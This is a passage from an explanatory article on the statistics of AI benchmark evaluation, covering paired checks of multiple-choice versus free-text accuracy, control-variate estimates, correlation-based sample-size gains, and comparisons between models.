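The news study by Suzgun and colleagues used a paired check of this kind. All six chatbots kept the same rank in both formats, whichever of the three models graded the answers. But the 850 pairs came from only 150 questions, and several chatbots are likely to get the same question wrong. A confidence interval for the average gap between formats should therefore treat the questions, not the pairs, as independent.

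The gap also varied by language. GPT-5 lost about 15 points overall but 32 in Arabic. The Arabic figure is imprecise because there were only 25 questions per language, but it is a reason to sample enough items from every language or topic that matters.

The subset used for a paired check should come from the benchmark itself. The main news test used 2,100 questions from February 2026, but its paired check used questions from a single day in April. This mismatch was hard to avoid with same-day news, but most specialist benchmarks don't have this problem.

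### Estimating free-text accuracy from letters

The subset can also be combined with letter scores from the rest of the benchmark. In the invented example, the model was right in free text on 66.7% of the items where its letter was right (150 of 225) and on 20% of those where its letter was wrong (15 of 75). Suppose that it gets 72% of the letters right on the full benchmark, slightly less than on the subset. Its estimated free-text accuracy is then

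0.72 × 66.7% + 0.28 × 20% = 53.6%

The subset alone gave 55%, but it happened to contain slightly easier items, and the letters correct for that.

Statisticians call a cheap measurement used in this way a control variate. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the idea to language systems. Prediction-powered inference is a more recent family of methods based on the same principle. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

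free-text accuracy on the subset + λ × (letter accuracy on the full set − letter accuracy on the subset)

When verdicts are right or wrong and the converted set is large, the best λ is the difference between the two percentages above. In the example, λ is 0.467, which gives the same 53.6%.

How much the letters help depends on ρ, the correlation between the two verdicts on the same item. When the converted set is very large, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ². The n free-text items are then worth as much as

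n/(1 − ρ²)

free-text items without letters. If the converted set has only N items, *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a formula that leads to a smaller number:

1 / [ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n]

The table applies both formulas to a subset of 300. The margin of error is for a free-text accuracy near 50% and a very large converted set.

| ρ | Worth with a very large set | Worth with 1,000 items | Margin of error |
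|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | ±5.7 points |
| 0.4 | 357 | 338 | ±5.2 points |
| 0.6 | 469 | 401 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.8 | 833 | 543 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.9 | 1,579 | 693 | ±2.5 points |

In the invented example, the correlation ρ is 0.41, so thousands of letter scores would add about as much information as 60 more free-text answers. The MATH results suggest a similar correlation for ordinary multiple choice, about 0.35. At that level, 300 free-text answers combined with the letter scores would be about as informative as 340 free-text answers alone.

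A large format gap makes a high correlation impossible. If a model's accuracy is p with options and q without, and p is the higher of the two, ρ can't exceed

√[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

ρ reaches this limit only if every item the model answers correctly in free text is also answered correctly with options. At the average accuracies in the medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, 82.3% with options and 50.9% in free text, the limit is 0.47, and 300 free-text answers could be worth at most 386. Guessing alone can also keep ρ below the 0.9 in the table. A model that knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest has a ρ of 0.77, which makes 300 answers worth 750.

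With the automatic metrics of 2018, Chaganty and colleagues reduced the number of human grades they needed by only 7% to 13%. Halving it would have required a correlation of about 0.71. The reduction was small partly because their human graders were inconsistent, which no metric can predict. A ρ calculated from real grades already includes the effect of this inconsistency.

The method also adds a small error, because the tester must estimate λ from the same subset. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses this error, which the large-sample formula leaves out. The error hardly matters with 300 items, but with a few dozen it could cancel the benefit of a weak correlation.

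A matcher's verdicts are a much better cheap supplement to expert grades than multiple-choice letters are. If experts graded 300 answers, a matcher graded a very large number, and the two correlated at 0.97, the combined estimate would be about as precise as one from 5,000 expert-graded answers. That correlation comes from the MATH experiment and is probably too high for medicine or law. The models would also have to write an answer to every question, but for models that reason in both formats this may cost little more than multiple choice.

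### Comparing two models

A letter score that helps estimate each model's accuracy may not help decide which model is better. To find out, the tester subtracts one model's mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the other's on every item, once for free text and once for letters. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human grades saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the two sets of differences. A correlation of 0.3 would save only about 9% of the grades.

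Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, where quality scores have more levels than right or wrong. For exam questions, this correlation could be lower or higher than either model's own ρ, so the tester has to calculate it from the subset. If the subset is small, Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test. This test doesn't assume that the estimate is normally distributed, but it does assume that the differences are symmetric around their mean.

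A paired check can also go out of date when a model is trained further. Liu, Zheng and colleagues gave GLM4-9B extra training on multiple-choice questions only. Its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2% on multiple-choice questions but stayed at 26.6% on open questions. When Liu, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding correct choices, its score on MMMU rose from 51.6% to 56.4% with options and fell from 21.4% to 17.1% without them. A team that used an old paired check to convert the new multiple-choice scores would have wrongly reported better free-text accuracy in both cases, so each new version of a model needs its own free-text sample.
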